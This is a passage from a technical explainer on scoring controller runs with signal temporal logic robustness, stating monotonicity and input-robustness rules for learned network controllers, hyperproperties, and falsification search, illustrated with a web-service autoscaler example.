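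Other tools hold each reading until the next one arrives. The breach then runs from minute 2 to minute 5, which just meets the deadline, and the score is +5 again. The same file can therefore pass in one tool and fail in another.

Latency between readings is unknown, but a bound on how fast it can change limits the error. If latency can't move by more than some amount e within one sampling step, the true robustness value lies within e of the one computed from the readings. Fainekos and Pappas proved this for evenly spaced samples that line up with the ends of the windows, using a slightly stricter definition of "until". With readings a minute apart and changes of up to 45 ms a minute, a score of +5 only shows that the true value is between −40 and +50. A pass on the readings proves a pass in continuous time only if the score exceeds e. Sampling more often helps if latency changes gradually,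 but not if it can jump, as it can when a server crashes.

### Computing it on long traces

The obvious way to evaluate "eventually" is to scan the whole window again for each starting moment. On a day of readings taken once a second, a 3-minute window needs over 15 million comparisons. Donzé and colleagues avoid this with a method that Daniel Lemire developed for signal processing. The program keeps a short list of the readings that could still be the largest in some window. When the window moves forward, it does the following:

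1. It removes the first entry if that reading is now too old for the window.
2. It removes entries from the end of the list as long as the new reading is at least as large, because the new reading will also stay in the window longer.
3. It adds the new reading at the end. The first entry is now the largest in the window.

These are the steps for the 3-minute deadline:

| Window | New margin | Removed as too old | Removed as beaten | List | Largest |
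|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 0–3 | 20, 10, −30, −60 | | | 20, 10, −30, −60 | 20 |
| Minutes 1–4 | −40 | 20 | −60 | 10, −30, −40 | 10 |
| Minutes 2–5 | 5 | 10 | −40, −30 | 5 | 5 |
| Minutes 3–6 | 15 | | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Each reading enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the program needs at most two comparisons per reading, however long the window is. For "always", it keeps the smallest reading instead. If straight lines connect the readings, it also has to check the values at the two ends of the window. Donzé and colleagues rewrite "until" as a combination of "eventually", "always" and an "until" without a time limit, which a single backward pass over the trace can evaluate.

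Their implementation in Breach, a toolbox for testing simulated systems, scored an "eventually" formula on 100,000 samples in about 0.02 seconds. DP-TaLiRo, the main alternative at the time, took 16.6 seconds. For "until", Breach took 0.23 seconds and DP-TaLiRo took about 8 minutes. On 100 samples, DP-TaLiRo was faster for "eventually", but both took a few thousandths of a second at most.

For a fixed formula, computing time grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Deep nesting can still make the computation slow, because each place where two lines cross can add a point that the next operator has to process. Donzé and colleagues built a family of formulas in which each further level doubles the number of points. On random formulas nested 20 deep, the result sometimes had more than 10,000 times as many points as the original signal. They doubt that people write such formulas, since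 hardly anyone could understand one. Tools that evaluate only at evenly spaced readings avoid this growth.

### What the number hides

Minimum and maximum each take their value from one reading, so the score doesn't reflect the others. With the 3-minute deadline, the +5 comes entirely from the 195 ms at minute 5. If a better controller had kept latency at 210 ms instead of 260 ms at minute 3, the score would still be +5. Under `always[0,1440] (latency ≤ 300)`, a day scores −40 whether latency is at 340 ms for only one minute or for the whole day.

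Donzé and Maler give a similar example for "eventually". Three signals must become positive within a window, and they get the same score because they have the same peak. One is positive for much of the window, one spikes briefly, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. Shifting the last signal slightly later makes it fail, but its score doesn't reflect this.

Combining margins in different units causes a different problem. Suppose latency must stay at or below 300 ms and processor use at or below 0.90. If they peak at 260 ms and 0.88, the margins are 40 and 0.02, so the score is 0.02. Latency could rise to 299.98 ms without changing the score. When both limits are exceeded, latency determines the score instead. With latency at 310 ms and processor use at 0.95, the score is −10, and it stays at −10 if processor use rises to 1.00.

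The safe-distance theorem still holds in such cases, but it is nearly useless for latency because it permits a change of less than 0.02 ms. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of how close the system came to failing would also be misled about which limit was at risk. The masking also hampers programs that search for failing runs, because pushing latency towards its limit doesn't change the score. Some search methods avoid this problem by treating each part of the formula separately.

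### Other ways to score a run

Several alternatives fix one of these problems, usually at the price of a guarantee.

| Version | What it adds | Sign matches the verdict | Size is a safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard value | | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised | Comparable units | Yes | Yes, on each signal's own scale |
| Plain average | Every moment counts | No | No |
| Sum of the failing margins | Long breaches score worse than short ones | Yes | No |
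| Smooth minimum and maximum | Every reading affects the score | Only if the smoothing error is small enough | Only after allowing for that error |
| Time-based | Shows how much delay a run can absorb | Yes, unless it is 0 | For shifts in time, not for changes in size |

**Normalisation** divides each margin by a scale chosen for its signal, and the choice of scales can change which controller scores higher. Suppose controller A has margins of 40 ms and 0.02 in processor use, and controller B has margins of 20 ms and 0.05. Dividing by the limits, 300 ms and 0.90, gives A a score of 0.022 and B a higher score of 0.056. Dividing by the measurement error, say 30 ms and 0.01, puts A ahead, with 1.33 to B's 0.67. Measurement error is often the better choice, because the score is then the factor by which the error would have to be multiplied before the verdict is in doubt.

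**Averaging** replaces the minimum in "always" with the mean margin. With a limit of 300 ms, an hour with 59 minutes at 200 ms and one at 340 ms then scores about +98, even though the run failed. A common fix is to use the average only when every reading passes, and otherwise to add up the failing margins, so that the score reflects how long the breach lasted. One minute at 340 ms then scores −40, and a full hour scores −2,400. But a passing score no longer shows how much the readings could worsen before the run failed. With 59 minutes at 200 ms and one at 299, the average is again about 98, although 2 ms more would break the requirement. *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lidén Eddeland, 2019) also includes an additive way of scoring, as part of work on testing models from Volvo Cars.

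**Smooth versions** of the score are mainly for training, where the score can serve as a reward. When the score is a plain minimum, gradient-based training learns from only one reading at a time. A common replacement for the minimum of n values x₁ to xₙ is −(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·x₁) + … + e^(−k·xₙ)), where a larger k gives a closer approximation. The result is never above the true minimum and at most ln(n)/k below it.

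The four window results in the latency example were 20, 10, 5 and 15. With k = 1 the formula gives 4.99. With k = 0.1 it gives −2.9, which has the wrong sign, but improving any of the four windows now raises the score, because the window with the 5 gets only about 46 per cent of the weight. A smooth maximum of the same kind overestimates the true maximum, so a formula that uses both can give a score that is too high or too low.

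Some smooth measures keep the sign exact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train neural network controllers with one that is positive if and only if the trace satisfies the formula (*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*). Their method for enforcing requirements doesn't allow "or", "until" or nested temporal operators, so it can't handle the latency requirement, which places "eventually" inside "always".

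Donzé and Maler define **time-based** scores. Each comparison is scored by how long its current truth value has already held, with a minus sign if it is false. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine these scores. If the result is s, the verdict stays the same when threshold crossings are delayed by less than s. Measuring how long each truth value will continue to hold gives the same guarantee for crossings that happen earlier.

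With the 3-minute deadline, the time score of the latency run is 0, because recovery comes at minute 5, the last minute allowed. A 4-minute deadline raises the score to 1 minute. However, the time score treats a breach at 201 ms and a breach at 2,000 ms the same if they last equally long. Donzé and Maler therefore also combine time and size by measuring how much delay a run can absorb while keeping a given margin. With the 4-minute deadline, a margin of 10 ms requires latency to fall to 190 ms, which happens only at minute 6 and leaves no room for delay.

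### Separating inputs from outputs

A vacuous pass can have a large positive score. Suppose the server count must reach 16 within 5 minutes whenever load is at least 3,000 requests per second. If load never exceeds 2,900, every run scores at least +100, whatever the controller does. The score can also understate a failure. If load peaks at 3,001 and the controller stops at 12 servers, 4 short of the requirement, the score is only −1, because the smallest change that would repair the run is to lower the load by one request per second.

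*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that can tell these cases apart. RTAMT is a Python library, with an optional faster version in C++, that computes the robustness value from a formula and a list of times and values. It can score a finished trace or follow a run as new readings arrive. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) also deals with runs that are still in progress. RTAMT can evaluate a formula at evenly spaced readings only, or at every moment, holding each reading until the next. It also connects to Simulink, which engineers use to simulate control systems, and to ROS, a common software framework for robots.

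In its interface-aware variant, the user marks each signal as an input or an output. The program then treats the inputs as fixed and calculates two numbers:

- Output robustness is how far the outputs could move before the verdict changed. In the server example it is −4 for the controller that stopped at 12 servers, and infinite when load never reached 3,000.
- Input vacuity is 0 if the inputs really tested the requirement. Otherwise it is the amount by which they could change while still deciding the verdict on their own. When load peaked at 2,900, it is 100.

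Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that must grant each request within 5 time units. In one failing run, the standard robustness is −1, because the request signal was only 1 above the threshold for a request. The output robustness is −2, because the grant signal fell short by 2. A learned controller's inputs come from customers or the weather, so the output robustness is usually the more relevant value.

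### Comparing two controllers

Suppose two autoscalers handle the same recorded traffic, and their lowest robustness values for the 3-minute requirement are +5 and +25 ms. The second controller's worst recovery was further inside the limit, so its runs would still meet the requirement with larger errors in the recorded latency. But it didn't necessarily have lower latency most of the time, use fewer servers, or react more steadily to small changes in its inputs. A controller that always runs 500 servers would probably score higher than both.

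The comparison also requires the same formula and the same run length. Extending the window of an outer "always" cannot raise the value, so a controller tested for a day tends to score worse than one tested for an hour. Two correct formulas for the same requirement can give different values, as with the overlapping server ranges.

Averaging values over many runs can hide a failure, just as average reward can. A controller that scores +10 on 99 days and −200 on one day averages +7.9, while one that scores +5 on all 100 days averages +5 and never fails. A better comparison lists the number of failed runs and the lowest value for each requirement, in that requirement's own unit, along with the minute when it occurred. An engineer can then look at that minute in the trace to see whether the controller or the traffic was responsible.

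## Stating how decisions should follow inputs

A program that checks a rule such as "higher load never means fewer servers" needs a definition of which pairs of inputs to compare and how much the decisions for each pair may differ.

### The general form

Zangooei and colleagues write such rules in one general form. If π(x) is the action that the controller chooses for input x, the rule is:

for all x in X and all allowed changes s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

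Here x is a list of numbers, such as load, latency and processor use. X is the range of inputs that the rule covers, and s is the change to those inputs, with separate limits for each. The function f turns the two actions into one number, and the tolerance d is its highest acceptable value.

For input robustness, all inputs may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the resulting change in the action, |π(x) − π(x + s)|. For policy monotonicity, one input rises by up to ε while the others stay fixed. If the action should rise with that input, f is π(x) − π(x + s), the amount by which the action falls instead. If the action should fall, f is π(x + s) − π(x). The paper's printed equation for the rising case reverses the terms, which would limit rises instead of falls, but its description and congestion-control example use the order given here.

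Suppose the server controller chooses 12 servers at 2,000 requests per second and 15 at 2,020, with the same latency and processor use. For monotonicity, f is −3, which is within any tolerance. For input robustness, f is 3, so the controller fails that specification if ε covers a change of 20 requests per second and d is 2. If it chose 10 servers at 2,020 instead, f would be 2 for both specifications.

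Earlier checks on learned controllers in networking mostly fixed x. For example, one check on Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality of streamed video, requires that it not choose the highest quality when the player has almost no video buffered and the connection has recently been as slow as some stated value. An engineer has to think of each such case and know a wrong answer for it. When x can vary, the engineer only has to know which way the answer should move, and the rule covers every decision in every run whose inputs stay within X.

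The input set X usually also contains combinations that never occur. Pensieve reads both the throughput and the download time of recent video segments. Throughput is the segment's size divided by its download time, so raising throughput alone describes a larger segment that took equally long to download, and such a segment may not exist. These combinations do no harm if the controller passes, but if it fails, someone has to check whether the input that caused the failure could occur.

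Wei, Jia and colleagues point out in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* that a network can fail to be monotonic even when all its training data come from a monotonic function. They define a network as monotonic if its output's rate of change with respect to the input is never negative. This definition works for a network with a smooth output, but when a controller picks one of 30 levels, its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps between levels, so comparing its decisions on two inputs is more useful.

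### Choosing the input, the direction and the sizes

Zangooei and colleagues wrote monotonicity rules for three controllers. Pensieve picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. CMARS, a radio controller, picks one of 15 or 30 allocation levels for a group of users. Aurora, a congestion controller, raises or lowers how fast a computer sends data over a network.

| Controller | Change in the input | Expected decision |
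|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Measured throughput rises | Bitrate no lower |
| Pensieve | More video in reserve | Bitrate no lower |
| CMARS | Other groups need more capacity | Allocation no higher |
| CMARS | Signal quality falls | Allocation no lower |
| Aurora | More packets arrive successfully | No switch from raising the rate to lowering it |
| Aurora | Latency falls towards its minimum | No switch from raising the rate to lowering it |

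ε was 0.01 throughout. The tolerance was 3 levels for Pensieve, 8 for CMARS with 15 levels, and 16 for CMARS with 30 levels.

For input robustness, the measurement error is a natural choice for ε. If the load meter is accurate to 1 per cent, the controller should not react strongly to a change of 1 per cent. With whole-number actions, d has to be at least 1, because any controller that sometimes chooses 10 servers and sometimes 11 has a boundary between the two, with inputs arbitrarily close together on either side.

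Monotonicity can have a tolerance of 0, because crossing a boundary in the expected direction is not a violation. A small ε is then enough, since if no increase of 100 requests per second ever lowers the server count, no larger increase can lower it either. With a positive tolerance, the permitted drops add up. For example, a controller that removes one server for every additional 150 requests per second passes with ε at 100 requests and d at 1, although it runs 20 servers at a load of 2,000 and only 10 at 3,500. Making ε as large as the whole range of loads catches this, but it can also make the rule harder to prove. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) uses a version with no limit on the input change and no tolerance.

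It also matters whether a change of exactly d counts as a violation. The 2026 paper describes a Pensieve violation as a drop of more than 3 levels, but its list of forbidden pairs includes drops of exactly 3, such as from 1080p to 360p. The radio tests likewise count a change of exactly 8 or 16 as a violation. For whole-number actions, stating the smallest forbidden change avoids this ambiguity.

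Aurora needs a different kind of tolerance because it chooses its actions partly at random. Its network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The controller draws a number from that distribution, then raises the sending rate if the number is positive and lowers it if negative. Zangooei and colleagues count a violation if the mean is at least 0.25 for the original input and at most −0.25 for the changed one. Each draw then has the same sign as its mean at least 69 per cent of the time, so with independent draws the controller raises the rate for the original input and lowers it for the changed one at least 48 per cent of the time. (The paper gives about 40 per cent.) A fall in the mean from 1.0 to 0.3 is not a violation, since the controller still usually raises the rate.

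In the general form, the second action can also come from a different controller. This makes it possible to find situations where a learned autoscaler and a simple threshold rule differ by more than 10 servers. Several inputs can also change together. For example, a congestion controller should not send faster when packet loss and latency both rise.

### Trend checks on recorded runs

A trend check needs only a trace, not access to the network. Chakravarthy and colleagues call a trace ordered if its states rise at every step on the inputs the engineer selects. The controller passes the check on that trace if its actions also consistently rise or fall, whichever the engineer expects.

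Suppose load is 100, 140 and 180 requests per second in three successive minutes, and the controller chooses 3, 4 and 3 servers. The monotonicity check fails because the server count falls from 4 to 3 while load rises. If the check tolerates a drop of one server (d = 1), the trace passes. The tolerance should apply to the drop from the highest count so far, not from the previous minute. Otherwise 6, 5, 4, 3 would pass with d = 1, although the controller removed half its servers while load was rising.

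Whether a trace passes the monotonicity check can depend on which inputs define the order. The five-minute trace from the first section fails when load alone defines it. If latency and processor use must rise as well, only the first three minutes are in order, and their counts of 10, 12 and 16 pass. Using more inputs makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer ordered traces to check.

Even a careful trend check does not test policy monotonicity, because other inputs also change along a trace, partly in response to the controller's own earlier actions. If new servers take two minutes to start, a controller may order several when traffic starts to climb, then release one when they come online and latency drops, even though traffic is still rising. That release can be sensible, but the trend check counts it as a failure.

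Noise can also make a strict check skip traces in which traffic is clearly rising. For example, it skips load readings of 100, 140, 139 and 180 because 139 is lower than 140. If most traces are like this, the few that remain may not be typical of how the service runs.

### Trends as formulas and as statistics

STL can express a trend check if the trace includes extra signals for how much each value changed since the previous minute. In the example above, load changed by +40 and +40, and the server count by +1 and −1. The formula is:

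`always[1,2] (if load_change > 0 then server_change ≥ 0)`

The score is −1 because the server count fell by one at minute 2. Replacing the 0 in `server_change ≥ 0` with −1.5 allows a drop of one server and raises the score to +0.5.

The same method can deal with some of the noise. The change signals can cover ten minutes instead of one, and the condition can require a rise of at least 50 requests per second, so that small fluctuations don't trigger it. But someone has to choose each of these numbers. Boufaied, Jukss and Bianculli discuss a similar difficulty with requirements about spikes, which engineers can characterize in several ways. "Load is rising" can mean that every reading is higher than the last, or only that the ten-minute average is higher than the previous one.

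The Mann-Kendall test checks for a trend in noisy data by comparing every pair of readings in a series. It adds 1 if the later reading is higher, subtracts 1 if it is lower, and adds nothing if they are equal. For the server counts 10, 12, 16, 18 and 17, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so the total is 8. If the five counts were in random order, a total of 8 or more would occur in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4 per cent of the time. The test therefore finds an upward trend despite the drop at the end. The counts 3, 4 and 3 give a total of 0, but three readings are too few for any conclusion, because even a perfect rise would occur by chance one time in six.

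The test takes one series at a time, so it doesn't relate the number of servers to load. Kendall's rank correlation does. It counts the pairs of minutes between which servers and load change in the same direction, then subtracts the pairs between which they change in opposite directions. It also works on traces in which load both rises and falls, which the ordered-trace check has to skip.

When used as significance tests, both statistics assume that readings are independent. Server counts in neighbouring minutes are usually similar because traffic changes gradually, so the tests can report slow random drift as a trend. More seriously, a trend can be significant even when individual decisions are wrong. An hour of readings has 1,770 pairs, and each reading appears in only 59 of them. A controller that dropped to one server for a single minute at the peak would still show a strong upward trend,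 so a trend test can supplement a limit on the size of a single drop but not replace it.

### VMware's comparison of controllers

Chakravarthy and colleagues used both kinds of property to choose between retrained controllers for customers' data centres. Their monotonicity score is the percentage of ordered traces on which the controller passes a version of the trend check. Their input-robustness score is the percentage of sampled states in which shifting selected inputs by up to 5 per cent leaves the action unchanged. A tolerance of 0 works here because not every state has to pass, and states close to a boundary between two actions lower the score only a little.

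Two experiments used simulated data. The first used four controllers trained about a week apart on similar workloads, and the second used five controllers trained at the same time on different workloads.

| Experiment | Controller | Reward | Monotonicity score | Input-robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar workloads | 1 | 131.5 | 88.1 | 99.0 |
| | 2 | 132.1 | 87.2 | 98.6 |
| | 3 | 131.8 | 86.1 | 98.0 |
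| | 4 | 131.9 | 94.1 | 99.0 |
| Different workloads | 1 | 132.1 | 87.2 | 98.6 |
| | 2 | 123.2 | 88.9 | 98.1 |
| | 3 | 134.4 | 83.6 | 96.1 |
| | 4 | 127.7 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| | 5 | 133.8 | 86.3 | 96.1 |

In the first experiment, the controllers earned similar rewards, but controller 4 scored 6 points higher on monotonicity than the next best. It also kept the highest input-robustness score when the researchers allowed larger shifts in the inputs. In the second experiment, they ruled out controllers 2 and 4 for low reward, although controller 4 had the best monotonicity score. Controllers 3 and 5 had the highest rewards but became unstable under larger shifts, so the researchers preferred controller 1.

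This is early evidence that such scores can distinguish controllers that reward cannot. It doesn't show that the higher-scoring controllers serve customers better, because the study didn't compare them on later workloads. The study also doesn't report how many ordered traces there were, so a gap of one or two points may not reflect a real difference. The paper suggests combining reward and the two scores into a weighted sum, with reward weighted most heavily. That would again let a controller make up for bad decisions with a higher reward.

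The monotonicity score is also less strict than its name suggests. The researchers checked the gaps between recorded states as well as the states themselves, so a trace with loads of 100, 140 and 180 becomes a series of ranges, including 100–140 and 140–180. For each range, a program computes lower and upper bounds on the actions the network can choose there. A step from one range to the next passes if at least one of these bounds doesn't fall. An appendix gives a stricter condition, which proves that the actions are in order: the upper bound for the earlier range must not exceed the lower bound for the later one. If the upper bound for the later range is below the lower bound for the earlier one, the actions are definitely out of order. If neither condition holds, the result is undecided.

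| Servers at load 100–140 | Servers at load 140–180 | Score | Stricter condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 4–6 | Accepts | In order |
| 3–5 | 4–6 | Accepts | Undecided |
| 3–5 | 2–6 | Accepts | Undecided |
| 4–6 | 3–5 | Rejects | Undecided |
| 4–5 | 2–3 | Rejects | Out of order |

In the third row, the controller might choose 5 servers at a load of 130 and 2 at a load of 150, and the step would still pass. A score of 94.1 therefore doesn't mean that 94.1 per cent of the traces are provably in order.

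The stricter condition has a practical problem, which may be why the score doesn't use it. A load of exactly 140 belongs to both load ranges, so the action at 140 belongs to both action ranges. The condition can hold only if that action is both the computed maximum of the first action range and the computed minimum of the second. The program's ranges tend to be slightly too wide, and even a small excess at that action leaves the step undecided. The condition also doesn't compare two loads within the same range, such as 110 and 130, so even a trace that meets it at every step doesn't establish policy monotonicity.

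### Why one run is not enough

No STL formula over single runs can express policy monotonicity. Suppose a controller obeyed the rule "higher load never means fewer servers" exactly when all its traces satisfied some formula. Consider controllers that read only the load, on a service where load stays at either 100 or 140 throughout a run. A controller that always chooses 4 servers obeys the rule, so its trace at load 100 must satisfy the formula. One that always chooses 3 also obeys the rule, so its trace at load 140 must satisfy the formula too. A controller that chooses 4 servers at 100 and 3 at 140 has only these two traces, so it satisfies the formula but breaks the rule.

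If load changes during a run, the change signals above can compare decisions a fixed number of minutes apart, but STL cannot pick out pairs of minutes that differ only in load, however far apart they are. Input robustness has the same problem. Anand, Murali and colleagues, in *Verification of Hyperproperties for Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates*, list robustness among the properties that need several runs.

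Computer scientists call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. Many come from computer security, where an observer should see the same outputs whatever secret data the system holds, which again means comparing runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extended linear temporal logic to such requirements, and in 2017 Luan Nguyen and colleagues did the same for STL. Their logic, HyperSTL, puts "for all runs" or "there exists a run" in front of a formula whose comparisons can refer to several runs at once. The server rule becomes:

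`for all runs r1, r2: always[0,60] (if load(r2) ≥ load(r1) and latency(r2) = latency(r1) and cpu(r2) = cpu(r1) then servers(r2) ≥ servers(r1) − d)`

This formula is nearly useless on recorded runs. Two runs almost never have exactly the same latency and processor use at the same minute, so almost every pair would pass vacuously. Accepting latencies within 5 ms of each other gives more pairs to compare, but then the remaining difference in latency could explain a difference in the decisions. It is better to create the pairs deliberately.

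Nguyen and colleagues intended HyperSTL for testing. *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) reports that it is very difficult to build a program that proves HyperSTL formulas, especially for systems modeled in commercial software such as Simulink. Searching for violations is easier, because a rule about all pairs of runs is broken if there exists one pair that breaks it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties*, explain that a formula containing only "there exists" reduces to ordinary STL on several copies of the system. A tester can therefore simulate two copies of the service side by side, record `load_1`, `load_2` and the other signals in one trace, and give it to a falsification tool that doesn't support HyperSTL. The robustness value of the combined trace also shows how close the pair came to breaking the rule.

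Zhao and colleagues' own problem is harder because it mixes the two kinds of quantifier. In one of their examples, a robot must choose a route that keeps an observer from telling early which of three targets it is heading for. Their program proposes a route, searches for other possible runs that spoil it, adds those to a list, and proposes a new route that handles every run on the list.

Two copies of the network are enough to check policy monotonicity and input robustness, and Zangooei and colleagues encode their rules for network verifiers this way. Two copies of the whole closed loop can test other rules, such as "a day with 10 per cent more traffic never has fewer servers at any minute". A controller can satisfy policy monotonicity and still break that rule. On the busier day it may add servers earlier, which lowers latency and processor use, and then run fewer servers than on the quieter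 day for a few minutes.

Checking pairs can take a lot of computation. *Hyperproperties* (2024), a post in the software newsletter Computer Things, estimates that a system with a million states has a trillion pairs to check. It adds that the problem is much smaller for a function, because a test can call it twice. A deterministic controller without memory is a function, so testing one rule on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and one changed version of each takes only 2,000 calls.

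Two runs may not be enough to test a controller that acts at random. A single pair of draws from Aurora's distributions can satisfy or violate the rule by chance, so the rule has to be about probabilities. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019) add probabilities to a logic of this type in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They check its formulas by sampling runs, which gives statistical guarantees instead of proofs.

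### Rules that pass too easily or point the wrong way

A constant controller, such as one that always runs 500 servers, satisfies every monotonicity and input-robustness rule. A large tolerance also allows other poor controllers to pass. In the radio tests with 30 levels, a change had to reach 16 units to count as a violation, so a controller that only assigns between 5 and 20 units would pass even if it gave a group more capacity whenever other groups needed it.

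The newsletter post describes a rule that excludes the constant case. A client's system had a setting meant to make it switch states more readily. The rule required that whenever the system switches with the setting off, it also switches with the setting on, and that in at least one situation it switches only with the setting on. For the autoscaler, a tester could confirm the second part by finding one pair of inputs where higher load gives more servers. A few ordinary limits are stricter, such as at most 5 servers at 500 requests per second and at least 12 at 4,000.

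Some actions have no order. If a controller chooses which of four data centres should handle a request, its choice cannot go up or down. Zangooei and colleagues leave such controllers to future work. An engineer can sometimes use a number attached to the action, such as the distance to the chosen data centre. Input robustness can also be defined as whether the choice stays the same, but then every controller that uses more than one data centre will fail somewhere, so only a score over sampled states is informative.

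The expected direction can also be wrong. A plausible rule such as "higher latency never means fewer servers" fails when an overloaded database is causing the delay, because each additional server opens more connections to the database and makes the delay worse. A controller that removed servers in that situation would be right, but it would violate the rule.

Zangooei and colleagues handle such cases by narrowing X. In their example, a controller sets a sending rate from its last several bandwidth measurements. Lower bandwidth should normally mean a lower rate, but keeping the rate up may be reasonable if the measurements were rising until the latest one dipped, so the engineer excludes inputs with that pattern from X. The autoscaler's rule could likewise exclude states where the database is busy, provided that database load is one of the controller's inputs. If it isn't, the rule cannot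 exclude those states, and the controller cannot tell the two situations apart.

Every exclusion weakens the rule, and with enough exclusions any controller will pass. An exclusion therefore needs a reason that comes from the system, such as the database connections, and not just the fact that the controller failed there. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that a program could propose rules by looking for inputs that consistently push a controller's decisions in one direction on real traces. Like a mined threshold, such a rule describes what the controller already does, so an engineer still has to decide whether that direction is right.

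## Searching for a run that fails

Falsification uses the score of each test run to choose the next one, looking for the input with the lowest robustness value. The procedure is a loop:

1. Describe the input signal by a few numbers, called control points, and give each an allowed range.
2. Choose a first set of numbers, often at random.
3. Turn the numbers into a signal and simulate the closed loop.
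4. Compute the robustness value of the trace.
5. If it is below zero, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
6. Otherwise, pass the numbers and the score to a search program, which proposes new numbers. Go back to step 3, unless the budget of runs is used up.

For the web service, the input is the load. Suppose five control points each set it for five minutes, anywhere from 1,500 to 4,000 requests per second. To keep the arithmetic easy to check, a crude simulator sets latency in milliseconds equal to the number of requests per second per server. The controller's target is one server per 160 requests per second, rounded up. It starts at the target, then adds or removes at most 3 servers a minute. The search program has no access to the simulator's or controller's rules. The requirement is that latency recovers to 200 ms or less within 3 minutes throughout a run from minute 0 to minute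 24, written `always[0,21] eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ 200)`.

| Run | Load in each five-minute block | Score (ms) | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400, 3,000, 2,000, 2,800, 2,200 | 40.0 | Starts here |
| 2 | 2,400, 3,100, 2,000, 3,900, 2,300 | 22.7 | Continues from run 2 |
| 3 | 2,400, 3,100, 2,300, 3,900, 2,300 | 37.5 | Goes back to run 2 |
| 4 | 2,400, 3,100, 1,700, 3,900, 2,300 | 5.0 | Continues from run 4 |
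| 5 | 2,400, 3,100, 1,600, 3,950, 2,300 | −7.9 | Stops |

In run 5, the load jumps from 1,600 to 3,950 at minute 15, when the service has 10 servers. Latency is 395, 304, 247 and 208 ms in minutes 15 to 18. It drops below 200 ms at minute 19, one minute too late.

### What the control points can express

If the five control points instead set the load at minutes 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24, with straight lines in between, load can rise by at most 417 requests per second each minute. That requires about 2.6 more servers a minute. The controller can add 3, so latency never stays above 200 ms for more than one minute, and no search can find the failure. Limiting the load to at least 2,000 also hides the failure, because the service then always has at least 13 servers before a jump and 22 by the fourth minute, which is enough for a load of 4,000.

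The gearbox requirement AT1, under which the car must stay below 120 for 20 seconds, has a similar problem. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes the throttle by seven control points over 50 seconds, joined by a smooth curve. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, just short of a violation. The third point is at 16.7 seconds, so the throttle starts closing before the 20 seconds are over. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2.

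More control points allow more kinds of signal but give the search more combinations to try. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) reports that simple, coarse signals usually either break the requirement at once or need only small changes to do so, which is a reason to start with few points. But a search that finds nothing with one set of control points might succeed with another. Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues therefore extended the search in *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* to cover the timing of the control points as well as their values.

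The input ranges should come from knowledge of the system's surroundings, such as the lowest load and fastest rise on record, with some allowance for worse conditions. The ARCH competition asks participants to justify their input descriptions from the problem statement, without using knowledge of where the failures are. For a second set of results, it requires all participants to use the same input signal format.

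### Choosing the next input

**Random sampling** requires no assumptions about the score. In the server example, a run fails only if a block with a load of at most 1,600 comes just before a block with a load above 3,800. A random block meets the first condition 4 per cent of the time and the second 8 per cent. The jump can happen in four places, so about 1.3 per cent of all inputs fail, and a random search needs 78 runs on average to find a failure. If the failure also required an independent event with a 1 per cent chance, the search would need about 7,800 runs.

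**Simulated annealing** makes a random change to the current input and continues from the new input if the score falls. If the score rises by d, it continues from the new input with probability e^(−β·d), which lets it leave an area where scores are low but nothing fails. In the table, β is 0.1. Run 3 scored 14.8 higher than run 2, so the search had a 23 per cent chance of continuing from run 3, but it did not. The program adjusts β during the search. The method assumes that failures tend to lie near inputs with low scores.

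With several inputs, how the program changes them also matters. Aerts and colleagues found that their tool moved all inputs in one joint step, so the input with the least room to move limited the others. To study this, they added an unconnected second input to the gearbox model. As a remedy, they drew the change for each input separately.

**CMA-ES** (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, moves the centre towards the ones with the lowest scores, and stretches the distribution in the directions that helped. For example, it could learn to lower the third load while raising the fourth. It uses only the order of the scores within a group, so a group whose scores are all equal gives it no information.

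**Bayesian optimisation** suits simulations that take minutes or hours. From the runs so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score m of any untested input, along with an uncertainty s. The search then picks the input with the highest expected improvement on the best score so far, b:

expected improvement = (b − m)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (b − m)/s

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 5. One candidate has a predicted score of 8 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has a predicted score of 20 with an uncertainty of 15. Their expected improvements are 0.06 and 1.25, so the search tries the second, although its predicted score is worse. The method assumes that nearby inputs have similar scores.

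The same kind of model can map where the controller comes close to failing. In *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021) choose each experiment where the model's prediction is likely to be wrong or uncertain. In simulation, a robot arm had to reach a cube on a table within a second. Their model captured the arc-shaped pattern of scores, including a dead zone near the robot's base, while models built from the same number of random or evenly spread experiments missed this pattern.

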